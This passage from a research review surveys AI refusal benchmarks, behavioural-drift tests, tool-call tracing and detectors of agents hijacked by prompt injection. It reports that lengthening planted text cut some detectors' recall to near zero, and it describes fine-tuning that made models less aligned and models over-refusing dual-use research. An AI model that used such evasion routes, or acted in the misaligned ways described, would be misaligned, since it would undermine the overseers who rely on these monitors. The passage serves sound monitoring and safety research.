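| Grok 4.20 | 46.3 | 3.0 | 81.7 | 0.79 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7 | 4.3 | 42.1 | 0.38 | 10.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8 | 3.8 | 17.0 | 0.13 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.00 | 1.3 |

Kimi K2.6 refused most often but hardly distinguished between benign and dual-use requests. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate but had the highest J. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than Opus 4.6 overall, but both refused every dual-use request, so the increase came from the benign and borderline ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused less than a tenth of the main requests but nearly all the openly harmful ones. Judged only by its overall rate of 7.8%, it might have seemed similar to Llama, which refused almost nothing in either test.

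GPT-5.4 Mini's measured refusal rate was 42% on the dual-use requests but only 11% on the openly harmful ones. This seems odd, and may be partly due to the choice of detector. The LLM judges measured the first rate and the phrase classifier measured the second. The classifier searches the first 600 characters of each response and can miss hedged refusals, so if this model tends to decline indirectly, its true refusal rate on harmful requests could be considerably higher.

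J also depends on the assumption that refusing the dual-use requests is right. These requests are set in legitimate research, and one asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be the start of a treatment. J therefore measures whether a model's refusals follow the benchmark's risk levels, and a biologist might reasonably prefer a model with a lower score. The rates describe the services as companies sell them, including any filters around the model. Nearly all Claude refusals cited safety policy, which Weidener and colleagues think is consistent with such a filter.

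A refusal rate also does not measure how dangerous the remaining answers are. Quan and colleagues used software to predict whether the protein sequences in models' responses were biologically plausible and toxic. GPT-5.2 refused 42% of the requests and DeepSeek-V3 refused none, yet about 24% of requests to each model led to a sequence that passed every screen. Across all 32 models, the correlation between the refusal rate and this measure of risk was −0.05. Some models that never refused could not design a plausible protein.

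## Behavioural drift: telling a changed model from ordinary variation

If a model refuses more requests this month than last month, the model may have changed, or its users may have started asking for riskier things. The best-known study of changes in model behaviour, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several tasks. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites its finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%.

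Ordinary variation is unlikely to explain a drop that large. Kaplan says that Chen and colleagues also asked the same version twice, and reported that it disagreed with itself at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. But the drop doesn't show that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. The score counts only replies that run exactly as written, so a model fails if it starts putting formatting marks or a sentence of explanation around correct code. That would be a serious problem for a developer whose software runs the replies automatically, but someone who copies the code by hand might not notice.

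Chishti and colleagues also mistakenly describe the drop as happening without a version change. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the study that found the drop compared openly different versions. The study is evidence that updates change behaviour, but not that OpenAI secretly changed a model.

Researchers disagree about what a drift test should detect. Some test whether the distribution of outputs has changed at all, because any difference can break a program or make an experiment impossible to repeat. Others choose a behaviour, such as toxicity, and test whether it has changed by an amount that matters.

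### Can a classifier tell old outputs from new ones?

A two-sample test assumes that two sets of data come from the same distribution and looks for evidence against that assumption. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) proposes using an ordinary classifier for this. In the procedure described in *Debugging AI With Adversarial Validation* (Husain, 2024), the operator labels every old output 0 and every new output 1, trains a classifier such as logistic regression on part of the data, and computes the AUROC on the rest.

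The AUROC will be close to 0.5 if the two versions write alike. An AUROC of 0.6 means that the new output scores higher in 60% of random pairs of old and new outputs. Husain treats 0.60 as a sign of drift, but the strength of this evidence depends on the sample size. With 30 old and 30 new outputs in the test set, the AUROC for an unchanged model has a standard deviation of about 0.075, so 0.6 would be unremarkable. With 500 of each, the standard deviation is 0.018, and 0.6 would be very strong evidence of a difference. These figures assume independent outputs. An operator can also measure the noise directly by running the test on two samples from the old version.

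Even a reliable AUROC of 0.6 doesn't show that the model got worse. Suppose 20% of the new version's replies open with "Certainly!" and none of the old version's do. A classifier that recognises only this difference has an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.20/2 = 0.60. If instead 2% of the new replies contain dangerous instructions and none of the old ones do, a classifier that recognises every dangerous reply reaches only 0.51. The AUROC therefore reflects how common a difference is, not how much it matters. It also stays the same if the operator swaps the two labels and retrains, so an improvement can produce the same value as a deterioration.

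A value near 0.5 doesn't prove that nothing changed. Husain warns that the classifier may lack the features that would reveal the change. When an interpretable classifier does find a difference, it can help explain it. In one example, Husain compared two files of chat data, and the most important tokens, which included "END-UI-FORMAT", pointed to an accidental change in a prompt template.

Differences between the prompts can also distort the result. If the old outputs are replies to customers in January and the new ones are replies to customers in June, the classifier may detect only a change in what customers ask about. Sending the same prompts to both versions avoids this, but both answers to a prompt then have to be in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the classifier may be trained on the old answer to a gardening question, associate gardening with the old version, and misclassify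 the new answer in the test. This can push the AUROC below 0.5.

### Word counts and sentiment

Some tests need no classifier. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) measure simple features of each text, such as word count or how positive it sounds, and compare the two model versions with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 40% of old replies and 55% of new ones are shorter than 100 words, and no other length gives a bigger difference, the gap is 0.15. The test then calculates how often chance would produce a gap that large.

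The main experiment used fictional reviews, news stories and tweets written by five OpenAI models, four of which OpenAI retired in January 2024. Word count and the share of long words distinguished the models about as well as more elaborate features did. As a check, Dima and colleagues split each model's texts in half and compared the halves on another feature, how predictable the text is to GPT-2. The test correctly found no difference between the halves for any of the five models.

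They then mixed texts from two models, since a provider might switch models while someone is collecting samples. With 11,000 texts in each sample, comparing word counts detected 97% of cases in which the share from the second model differed by three percentage points, but none in which it differed by two. With 22,000 texts, it detected 84% of two-point differences and no one-point differences. It missed the one-point differences at this sample size because replacing 1% of the texts can shift the cumulative distribution by at most one point, whereas two independent samples of 22,000 texts from the same model differ by more than 1.3 points about one time in twenty. Real monitoring may be less sensitive than this experiment suggests, because some gaps between mixtures were so small that the samples must have shared most of their texts.

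Another experiment shows why a detected change can be hard to interpret. The researchers had Llama 3 70B write 3,000 book reviews, then repeated this with an added instruction to ignore the statement that it was "the darkest and saddest LLM ever". Individual reviews still looked ordinary, but average sentiment, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.58 to 0.42. Changing the wording to "brightest and happiest" also lowered sentiment from the original level, to 0.48. The test detected both changes, but someone who saw only the lower sentiment would probably have guessed wrong about what the second instruction said.

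### Tracking token probabilities

Token probabilities can reveal much smaller changes than the finished text. Chauvin and colleagues send a model the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Even an unchanged model returns slightly different values each time, partly because the server processes requests in varying batches. They therefore repeat the request, average each token's log probability in each period, and take the mean absolute difference between periods. If three tokens average −0.5, −1.5 and −2.0 in one period and −0.6, −1.3 and −2.0 in the next, the absolute differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0, with a mean of 0.1. A permutation test then shuffles the responses between the two periods many times and counts how often the shuffled responses give a larger difference.

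To test the method, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five open models, for example by fine-tuning them or adding noise to their weights. The method's AUROC, which here measures how often a comparison with an altered model gives a larger difference than a comparison of the original with itself, was 0.915. A rival method based on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions reached 0.878. The confidence intervals overlap, so the clearer advantage is cost. Hourly monitoring for a year would cost an estimated $0.14, compared with $332 for the algebra questions.

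Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (particular models served by particular providers) every hour for over four months and identified 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. Because they had no record of the true changes, they flagged a difference only if it was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average and also large in absolute terms. This very cautious rule probably missed many changes as small as those in the benchmark. When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

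Log-probability tracking can't distinguish a new model from new software or hardware. In one flagged case, the probabilities stayed the same while the tokens attached to them changed, which suggests a superficial change in how the system converts tokens to text. The researchers accept this limitation, arguing that providers should disclose any systematic change because it can affect reproducibility.

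Only 23% of the endpoints they reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that needs only text. It searches for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At the lowest temperature setting, where the model nearly always picks the most likely token, a tiny change in the weights can change which one it picks. Over 23 days, this method found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. The public changelog of one provider, Together AI, confirms that one of these changes was a redirect of requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model. This is better evidence than exists for any of the 37 earlier cases. However, neither method shows how the model's behaviour changed.

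### Testing one behaviour with a tolerance

In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) choose a behaviour and a function that scores it from 0 to 1. For toxicity, they use Perspective API, an automatic scorer. They then send each prompt to the old and new versions of the model and score both replies.

The statistical test works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed, starting with 1 unit of money. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier prompts, converts each toxicity score into a number between −0.5 and 0.5. The test multiplies the money by 1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score). If the network gives 0.3 for the old reply and 0.1 for the new one, the money grows by a factor of 1.2. Seventeen such results in a row would turn 1 unit into about 22.

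If the two versions have the same distribution of scores, the factor averages 1 whatever the network has learned, so the bettor cannot expect to profit. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units to at most 5%. An auditor who declares a change at 20 units can therefore check after every prompt without raising the chance of a false alarm over the whole audit above 5%.

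To allow for small changes, the test divides each factor by e^ε, where ε is the tolerance. With ε = 0.05, the factor of 1.2 shrinks to 1.14, and the bettor needs 23 such results instead of 17. The tolerance is the largest difference in average φ that the auditor will accept, for any network the test allows. Such a difference is harder to interpret than a percentage of toxic replies. The auditor could choose the tolerance by measuring the distance between the old version and the same model with slightly different sampling settings, then allowing at least that much.

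Richter and colleagues tested the method at zero tolerance by fine-tuning away the safety training of Llama 3 8B, Gemma and Mistral. Using up to 2,000 replies from each version, the audit detected nearly 80% of even the least altered versions of Llama, and it needed fewer replies to detect more heavily altered ones. False alarms stayed below 5% when they compared each original model with itself, but they repeated this comparison only 24 times, so the mathematical guarantee is stronger evidence than the experiment. The test also reacts when toxicity falls, so the auditor has to check the scores to see whether the model got worse.

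### An instrument that states its precision

Kaplan reports changes in percentage points and calculates the smallest change the test could have detected. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, measures self-interest. The desired ("aligned") answer is to decline resources or access that the task doesn't require. Drift is the change in the share of aligned answers between two versions of the model. Each comparison pairs the two versions' answers to the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions don't distort the result.

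In the null test, every model configuration answered all the questions twice, so the true difference between the two runs was zero. Across 40 configurations, the two measurements of self-interest typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in two cases, the number expected by chance. Most of the noise came from variation in the models' own answers. The AI judge that labelled the answers accounted for 2% to 16% of the noise, so adding questions would improve precision more than finding a better judge.

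A two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a drift of 2.8 standard errors, taken here as the smallest detectable drift. This was about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning switched on and 8 to 11 points for the more variable Llama 3.1 8B. Halving these figures would take four times as many questions. Detecting changes in rare behaviours takes far more data. Kaplan estimates that detecting a rise in misaligned answers from 0.4% to 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version.

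Kaplan created drift of known strength to check that the instrument detects real changes. He fine-tuned both models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. He compared the results with those of a model fine-tuned only on correct answers, because fine-tuning can change behaviour whatever the content. Fine-tuning on correct answers alone lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points.

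The table shows the change in self-interest, in percentage points. A negative number means fewer aligned answers.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama (no reasoning) | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

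With reasoning on, the 75% version of Qwen seemed unchanged, and the interval ruled out a shift of more than about 3 points. With reasoning off, the same weights showed a shift of 30 points. The first result was precise but applied only to the setting Kaplan had tested. In a separate run, only 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the shift from 21 points to 5.

The model doesn't seem to have been hiding bad intentions, since misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 replies from the 75% version. A simpler explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. A company that always leaves reasoning on might care most about the first row of the table. But operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, and Kaplan recommends testing both settings. The experiment used two small models and deliberate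 fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how often ordinary updates cause hidden shifts.

Testing named behaviours also can only find changes in what someone chose to measure. In a preliminary run, a combined score for seven behaviours showed no clear change, although self-interest had fallen by about 18 points. Readings of the model's activations depend less on the choice of questions, but they are also less specific. Fine-tuning on correct advice moved Qwen's power-seeking reading about twice as far as the harmful content then moved it.

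### Chance, inputs and infrastructure

A single changed answer is weak evidence of drift. Chishti and colleagues found that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, and they took this as a sign of a silent infrastructure change. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, and the same prompt sometimes passed in one run and failed in another. A model that fails one run in ten will pass four in a row about two times in three, so chance is at least as good an explanation.

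A fixed set of prompts rules out a change in the inputs, but not in the infrastructure. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues recount that in 2025, bugs in Anthropic's systems affected up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their worst and went undetected for weeks. Users received worse replies because of the service around the model. Kaplan's readings for an unmodified model also varied between servers by up to about 3 points, which is as large as the smallest drift the instrument can detect.

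### When the judge changes

Many drift measurements depend on an LLM judge, and a provider can update the judge too. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out when it scores both versions, but this holds only if the judge stays the same between scorings. If an operator has saved the old replies, the current judge can rescore them along with the new ones, but continuous monitoring needs a cheaper check.

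*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a fixed set of "anchors", outputs that people have already scored. The current judge rescores one of them at regular intervals. The anchors and their human scores never change, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores shifts, the judge must have changed. One betting test, similar to that of Richter and colleagues, monitors the anchors, and another monitors new outputs. If the anchor test raises an alarm first, or within a set number of items after the other test, the method attributes the change to the judge.

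When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method identified the cause in all 60 runs. A stricter scoring prompt was harder to identify, because it lowered the scores of new outputs and made the product appear worse. With a window of 300 items, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. On a second dataset, of summaries, it was correct in all 240 runs. If the product and the judge change at about the same time, however, the rule attributes the change only to the judge, so a real deterioration in the product may go unnoticed for longer.

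Li also tested a common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test on the most recent scores whenever a new one arrives. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one grows with every test, and 27 independent tests would bring it to about 75%. Tests on overlapping data are not independent, so reaching 75% takes more of them, but a monitor that runs all day will run enough.

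### The GPT-4o evaluation that gave two answers

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports a case in which a judge seemed to change within weeks. An agent chose among eleven prompting strategies, such as "solve step by step", and GPT-4o judged its answers against those from a fixed strategy. Wins increased a strategy's weight and losses reduced it. Liu then measured how much the weights learned on text tasks affected what the agent later learned on visual tasks, with 0 meaning no effect.

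In May 2026 the average over eight runs was 1.18. In June, Liu repeated the experiment with the same protocol, and all eight runs gave exactly 0. Chance can't plausibly explain this difference, and Liu concludes that the only plausible cause is a silent update to GPT-4o.

The evidence for an update is weak. Liu requested gpt-4o-2024-08-06, a dated version that is supposed to stay fixed. Chauvin and colleagues tracked that version from June to December 2025 and detected no change in it or in the other OpenAI endpoints they monitored. This doesn't rule out an update in 2026, but it gives no reason to expect one. Liu also reached the model through an outside service, api2d, in both months. A fault there, or a switch to another model, could have changed the results without any action by OpenAI.

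On June 27 the effect returned when Liu used a different service, DMXAPI. All ten runs showed strong effects, averaging 1.25 and 1.01 for two ways of updating the weights. A silent update could have removed the effect only if OpenAI reversed the update within weeks, or if the two services delivered different models under the same name. Liu calls the DMXAPI test an official API replication in one passage but writes in another that nobody attempted an official replication.

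The exact zeros are also suspicious. The agent picks strategies at random, so two training runs with different starting weights should almost never end with identical weights, even if GPT-4o's preferences had changed completely. One would expect identical weights if the program never updated them, for instance because the service returned errors or replies the program couldn't read. In a separate calibration experiment, another GPT-4o result showed exactly equal weights and an accuracy of zero, and Liu excluded it as a data artefact. The June zeros may have a similar cause. To find out, Liu would need to check the raw June replies for valid verdicts. Sending the same comparisons through both services on the same day would also have shown whether the service was responsible.

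## Changes in tool use: what traces of tool calls reveal

An agent can change its behaviour without changing what it tells the user. Suppose an airline's agent stops checking the fare rules before it issues refunds. Its closing messages may stay the same, but the check will be missing from the trace. Traces can therefore reveal drift between two versions of an agent. They can also show that a single session has gone wrong, for example because the agent followed instructions an attacker hid in an email.

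### Comparing tool frequencies

A new version may call different tools, or call the same tools more or less often, in another order, or with different arguments. It may also skip a call the task needs, or call a tool that doesn't exist. The simplest comparison is to count how often each version calls each tool. In this invented example, the operator sends the same 100 requests to both versions of the airline's agent.

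| Tool | Old calls | Old share | New calls | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up booking | 200 | 40% | 180 | 45% |
| Check fare rules | 150 | 30% | 60 | 15% |
| Issue refund | 100 | 20% | 100 | 25% |
| Transfer to a person | 50 | 10% | 60 | 15% |
| Total | 500 | 100% | 400 | 100% |

The total variation distance between the two versions is half the sum of the absolute differences in share, or (5 + 15 + 5 + 5)/2 = 15 percentage points. It is 0 when the shares are identical and 100 when the versions have no tools in common. A permutation test that randomly swaps the old and new traces of each request can show whether a distance this large is likely to arise by chance. The test has to swap whole traces because the calls within a session depend on each other.

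A tool's share of calls can mislead when the total number of calls changes. Here, refunds rose from 20% to 25% of calls, although the agent issued 100 refunds both times. Calls per request show the change more clearly. Fare-rule checks fell from 1.5 to 0.6 per request, while refunds stayed at 1.

Counts also don't show changes in order. If the agent checks the fare rules after paying the refund instead of before, every number in the table stays the same. Counting consecutive pairs of calls would show the change. Neither kind of count includes the calls' arguments, so a refund of $6,860 looks the same as one of $686.

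### FrogNano's lost habit

In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small coding agent of the same name by reinforcement learning in five rounds, each with about 300 new synthetic tasks. The agent can make several tool calls in one step, such as opening three files at once. The table shows the share of tool-using steps in which it did so, and how many tasks it solved on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software.

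| After round | Steps with several calls | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.28% | 49.1% |
| 2 | 41.48% | 53.1% |
| 3 | 0.16% | 56.7% |
| 4 | 0.46% | 59.1% |
| 5 | 1.79% | 61.5% |

The habit almost disappeared in the third round while the success rate kept rising, so a monitor that tracked only success would not have detected the change. Comparing tool frequencies might not reveal it either, because opening three files in one step gives the same counts as opening them in three steps. The researchers began to penalise long responses in the same round, but they did not test whether the penalty caused the change.

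The agent became slower because it made several tool calls in one step less often. When the researchers fine-tuned the final version with extra examples from the second round, the share of steps with several calls rose to 17.7% and the average run fell from 53.5 steps to 36.6. The share of tasks solved fell slightly, to 59.6%.

Another change depended on the prompt. On its training tasks, the final agent began by searching for TypeScript files 82% of the time, although all the training programs were in Python. It did so in only 4% of runs on the evaluation tasks, so an operator who tested only those would have seen little of this behaviour. Some changes were improvements. The original model checked its own work in 53% of runs, and the final one did so in 94%.

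### Changes that come from outside the model

An agent's tool use can also change because someone edited the tools. To tell this apart from a change in the model, an operator can run both model versions with the old tool descriptions, then run one version with both sets of descriptions. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) reports the second comparison for Qwen3.5-9B, changing how the tools looked to the model but not what they did. The table gives accuracy on 300 tasks.

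| Change to the interface | Before | After | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated examples in descriptions | 0.760 | 0.747 | 0.013 |
| Renamed parameters | 0.767 | 0.760 | 0.007 |
| One added tool with a similar description | 0.757 | 0.710 | 0.047 |
| All three | 0.763 | 0.713 | 0.050 |

The four "before" figures come from the same unchanged interface and differ by up to 0.010, so the two smallest drops may be noise. Adding a tool caused nearly all of the decline. But each task originally offered only one tool, so the addition gave the model a choice for the first time. Adding a tool to a set of fifty might have a much smaller effect.

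Many of the resulting errors are easy to catch. A validator, a program that compares each call with the tool's current description, flagged 20 of the 22 new failures as invalid or incomplete calls, and all 45 on a second benchmark with harsher changes. When the model received the validator's error messages and tried again, it corrected 19 of the 22 and 33 of the 45. These counts cover only tasks the model had solved before the change. Among all wrong calls after the change, the validator missed 22 of 85 on the first benchmark and 11 of 84 on the second, because those calls were well formed.

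Indirect prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in a tool's result, leaves a different pattern. It changes the agent's behaviour only in sessions that read the planted text, and only after the agent reads it. An operator who suspects a particular result can replay the session without the planted text. If the agent then does what the user asked, the text was probably responsible, though ruling out chance may take several replays.

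### Invented, wrong and missing calls

*Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) lists five errors. An agent can name a tool that doesn't exist, choose an unsuitable tool, give an invalid argument, omit a required argument, or answer without calling the tool.

A program can detect an invented tool without a classifier by looking up the tool's name in the list of available tools. Akash and Gupta, in *Tool-Existence Hallucination Is Tier-Dependent and Intra-Family Non-Monotonic*, found no invented tools in 2,599 calls by five Anthropic models. Among Qwen3 models, the rate of invented tool calls rose from 0% at 0.6 billion parameters to 1.87% at 14 billion, then fell to 0% at 32 billion. When they added a program that checks each name and returns a "tool not found" message for invented ones, the Qwen3 models' invented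 calls fell from 14 in 973 to none in 945.

A call to a real but unsuitable tool is harder to detect. *Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?* tested seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and found that the model's own uncertainty helped little. Token probabilities and agreement among five samples had AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.62 on hallucinated calls. The paper attributes this to the calls looking normal, with a plausible tool name, correctly formatted arguments and ordinary token probabilities. The format dictates much of a call, such as brackets and parameter names, so the model gives these tokens high probability whether or not it has chosen the right tool. Repeated sampling misses confident errors here too. Probes did much better, with best AUROCs of 0.957 on a 3-billion-parameter model, 0.888 at 8 billion and 0.917 at 14 billion.

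Healy and colleagues got a different result for repeated samples. On calculator-like tasks, disagreement among three samples identified wrong calls with a precision of at least 0.99 on all three of their models, and with recall of 0.79 on GPT-OSS-20B, 0.73 on Llama 3.1 8B and about 0.45 on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They report higher recall for their probe, but that figure averages over correct and wrong calls. For wrong calls alone, the probe's recall was 0.53, 0.61 and 0.62 respectively, so it was ahead only on Qwen. The comparison is rough, because the accuracies reported for Llama imply that the two methods were tested on different proportions of wrong calls. The two papers used different tasks and models, so it is unclear why repeated samples worked in only one of them.

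*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) found that probes on a model's middle layers could catch kinds of error that were missing from the probes' training data.

A missing tool call leaves no text to score, so the detector has to know which calls the task requires. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, wrote a check for missing calls in simple research tasks and another that recalculates the agent's stated total from the tool results. Recalculation alone caught 60% of failed runs, and the two checks together caught 96%, with no false alarms on 63 successful runs. Dubey had written the checks after looking at those failures, so a later test on 120 new runs is better evidence. In that test, the two checks caught 93% of failures, with no false alarms on 64 successful runs. However, someone has to list the required calls in advance, which is practical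 for refunds but not for open-ended research.

### When a keyword counts as a call

Some benchmarks decide whether a model used a tool by searching its response for the tool's name. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (Santillana, 2026) shows that this method can badly misjudge tool use. Two small Spanish-language security models, with 0.66 and 1.1 billion parameters, scored 0.660 and 0.650 on such a test. Santillana then gave each model examples from its own training data and required a correctly formatted call. The smaller model produced one for all six examples and the larger model for none.

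A response can pass the keyword test by mentioning a tool without calling it. For example, "you could use bash_exec to inspect the log" contains the right name, but no tool runs. Where a call should begin, the larger model's probability of producing the marker that opens one was only about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000.

Six examples are very few, but the gap remained in a larger test of 269. The smaller model produced well-formed calls 93% of the time, compared with 10% for the version of the larger model that Santillana later retrained, measured before retraining. If an update turned the smaller model's behaviour into the larger one's, a drift monitor based on keywords would record a change of only 0.01, even though the agent had almost stopped using tools.

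A format check can mislead in the other direction if every test prompt needs a tool call. Santillana also wrote prompts that mentioned a software vulnerability or a shell command but needed no call. The smaller model correctly made no call on only 9% of these prompts, and the retrained larger model on 17%.

### Tool names alone, or arguments and results too

Researchers who build detectors of hijacked agents disagree about how much of a trace to use. Content-blind detectors receive only tool names, the number of arguments and the length of each result. These records are small and contain little customer data, and the planted text never reaches the detector. A content-blind detector can notice that an agent asked to summarise an email went on to make a payment, but not that an agent asked to pay a bill paid the wrong account, because the tool and the number of arguments are the same as in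 the correct payment.

Detectors that read content receive the arguments and often the results of tool calls, so their input includes the account number. But a detector trained on this text can learn the wording of one set of attacks, and it may flag a session because it contains planted text, even if the agent ignored that text.

### The study of hijacked agents

Abbasi and colleagues tested both kinds of detector. They first examined eleven earlier evaluations found through targeted searches. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16.5% and 86.3% of each test set that contained both attacked and normal traces, and no evaluation varied that share. Only four evaluations reported a measure that doesn't depend on a single threshold. Six did not test on data from a second source, and only one tested attackers who adapt to the detector.

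The researchers used two benchmarks for their own experiments. AgentDrift has 12,536 synthetic traces written by a Llama model, covering email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. Of these, 5,536 are attacked, 4,000 are benign, 1,500 are failed attacks and 1,500 are "hard negatives", harmless traces that are difficult to tell from attacks. AgentDojo provides recorded runs of five commercial models. From these, they used 2,294 runs in which the attack succeeded and 392 runs without an attack, and scored 4,987 unsuccessful attacks separately.

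The three content-blind detectors were a logistic regression on ten behavioural features (such as trace length and result length), a combined regression that added a count for each tool to those features, and a recurrent network that processed the tool names in order. Two trained detectors used the full traces, including their content. One used TF-IDF and the other used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each step.

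The last detector, AlignmentCheck, is a prompt released by Meta. It has a language model decide whether each new action serves a goal other than the user's, given the earlier actions. The prompt includes each tool call's arguments but not its results, so the model never receives the planted text. Abbasi and colleagues ran it with Llama 3.3 70B and with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and did not train it on either benchmark.

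| Detector | AUROC on AgentDrift | Precision on AgentDrift if 2% of sessions are attacked | AUROC on AgentDojo, without training on it | AUROC on AgentDojo, after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural regression | 0.830 | 0.054 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined regression | 0.879 | 0.076 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Recurrent network | 0.936 | 0.238 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step embeddings | 0.998 | not reported | 0.481 | 0.956 |
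| TF-IDF | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.520 | 0.996 |
| AlignmentCheck (Llama) | 0.856 | 0.073 | 0.930 | not trained |
| AlignmentCheck (Claude) | 0.817 | 0.054 | 0.934 | not trained |

The combined regression has an AUROC of 0.879, but if attackers hijacked 20 of 1,000 sessions, it would flag about 203 sessions, of which only about 15 would be real attacks. Its precision would be 0.117 if all the harmless sessions were benign traces and 0.039 if all were hard negatives.

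The content-blind detectors also relied heavily on the length of tool results, which an attacker partly controls. Attacked traces in AgentDrift tend to have shorter results. Lengthening the planted text cut the combined regression's recall from 77% to 3% and the recurrent network's from 68% to zero. The researchers did not test whether the lengthened attacks would still have worked.

### Unfamiliar tools

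Companies often add tools, so a detector will have to classify calls to tools that were absent from its training data. Abbasi and colleagues define tool coverage as the fraction of test calls that go to tools found in the harmless training traces. If seven of ten calls go to such tools, coverage is 0.7.

To lower coverage without changing anything else, they hid a random share of the tool names at test time. With full coverage, the recurrent network had the highest AUROC (0.936), followed by the combined regression (0.879) and the behavioural regression (0.830). With no coverage, the order reversed, and the recurrent network fell to 0.674 and the combined regression to 0.787. The behavioural regression stayed at 0.830 because it uses no tool names. The combined regression had already lost its advantage over the behavioural regression at about half coverage.

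The detectors failed because they received inputs unlike any in their training. When a session contains only unfamiliar tools, every tool count in the combined regression is zero. In tests that removed a whole domain, the trained weights turned those zeros into a constant that multiplied the predicted odds of an attack by about five to seven for every session, harmless or not. This constant caused false alarms but didn't affect the ranking of sessions. The ranking got worse because it depended only on the behavioural features, whose weights had been fitted to work alongside the tool counts. The recurrent network represents all unknown tools with a single code that never occurred in training, so the code's effect on the score was arbitrary.

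The researchers reduced the problem by replacing a random 20% of the tool names with the "unknown" code during training. The network's AUROC with no coverage rose from 0.674 to 0.794, and with full coverage it was 0.943, no worse than before. Its false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%, whereas the original network's had risen from 4.5% to 74%. The full reversal may be less common in practice, because the combined regression did not consistently fall behind the behavioural one when the researchers removed groups of tools in AgentDojo's recorded runs.

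### Moving to another benchmark

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.473 to 0.520, and every confidence interval included 0.5. The same designs reached 0.741 to 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo, so most of them could have learned the task. Of the trained detectors, TF-IDF did best within each benchmark but was almost useless when transferred, which suggests it had learned each benchmark's wording. For instance, five fixed phrases from the attacks occur in 99.6% of AgentDojo's hijacked traces and in none of its benign ones.

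The benchmarks differ in their tools, models, attacks and definitions of a hijacked session, and the experiment can't show which difference caused the failure. Tool coverage was only 0.075, but unfamiliar tool names can't be the whole explanation, because the behavioural regression also failed.

AlignmentCheck's AUROC of 0.930 shows that a detector can rank AgentDojo's traces well without training on them. One plausible reason is that it checks whether an action serves the user's request, a criterion that means the same thing for any set of tools. Hiding tool names lowered its AUROC on AgentDrift from 0.856 to 0.765, so it does depend on informative names. The 0.930 may be somewhat optimistic because Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo.

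AlignmentCheck was also better at distinguishing successful attacks from failed ones. It flagged 21% of the failed attacks on AgentDojo with Llama and 6% with Claude. TF-IDF flagged 31% even after training on AgentDojo, presumably because the planted text was there whether or not the agent followed it.

A detector that ranked runs well could still raise mostly false alarms. With Llama, AlignmentCheck flagged 90% of hijacked and 17% of benign AgentDojo runs, which gives a precision of 0.096 if 2% of sessions are attacked. With Claude, it flagged only 4% of the benign runs, for a precision of 0.320. The confidence interval is wide (0.203 to 0.591), partly because there were few benign runs. On AgentDrift, the Claude version's precision was 0.054.

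### Moving to another deployment

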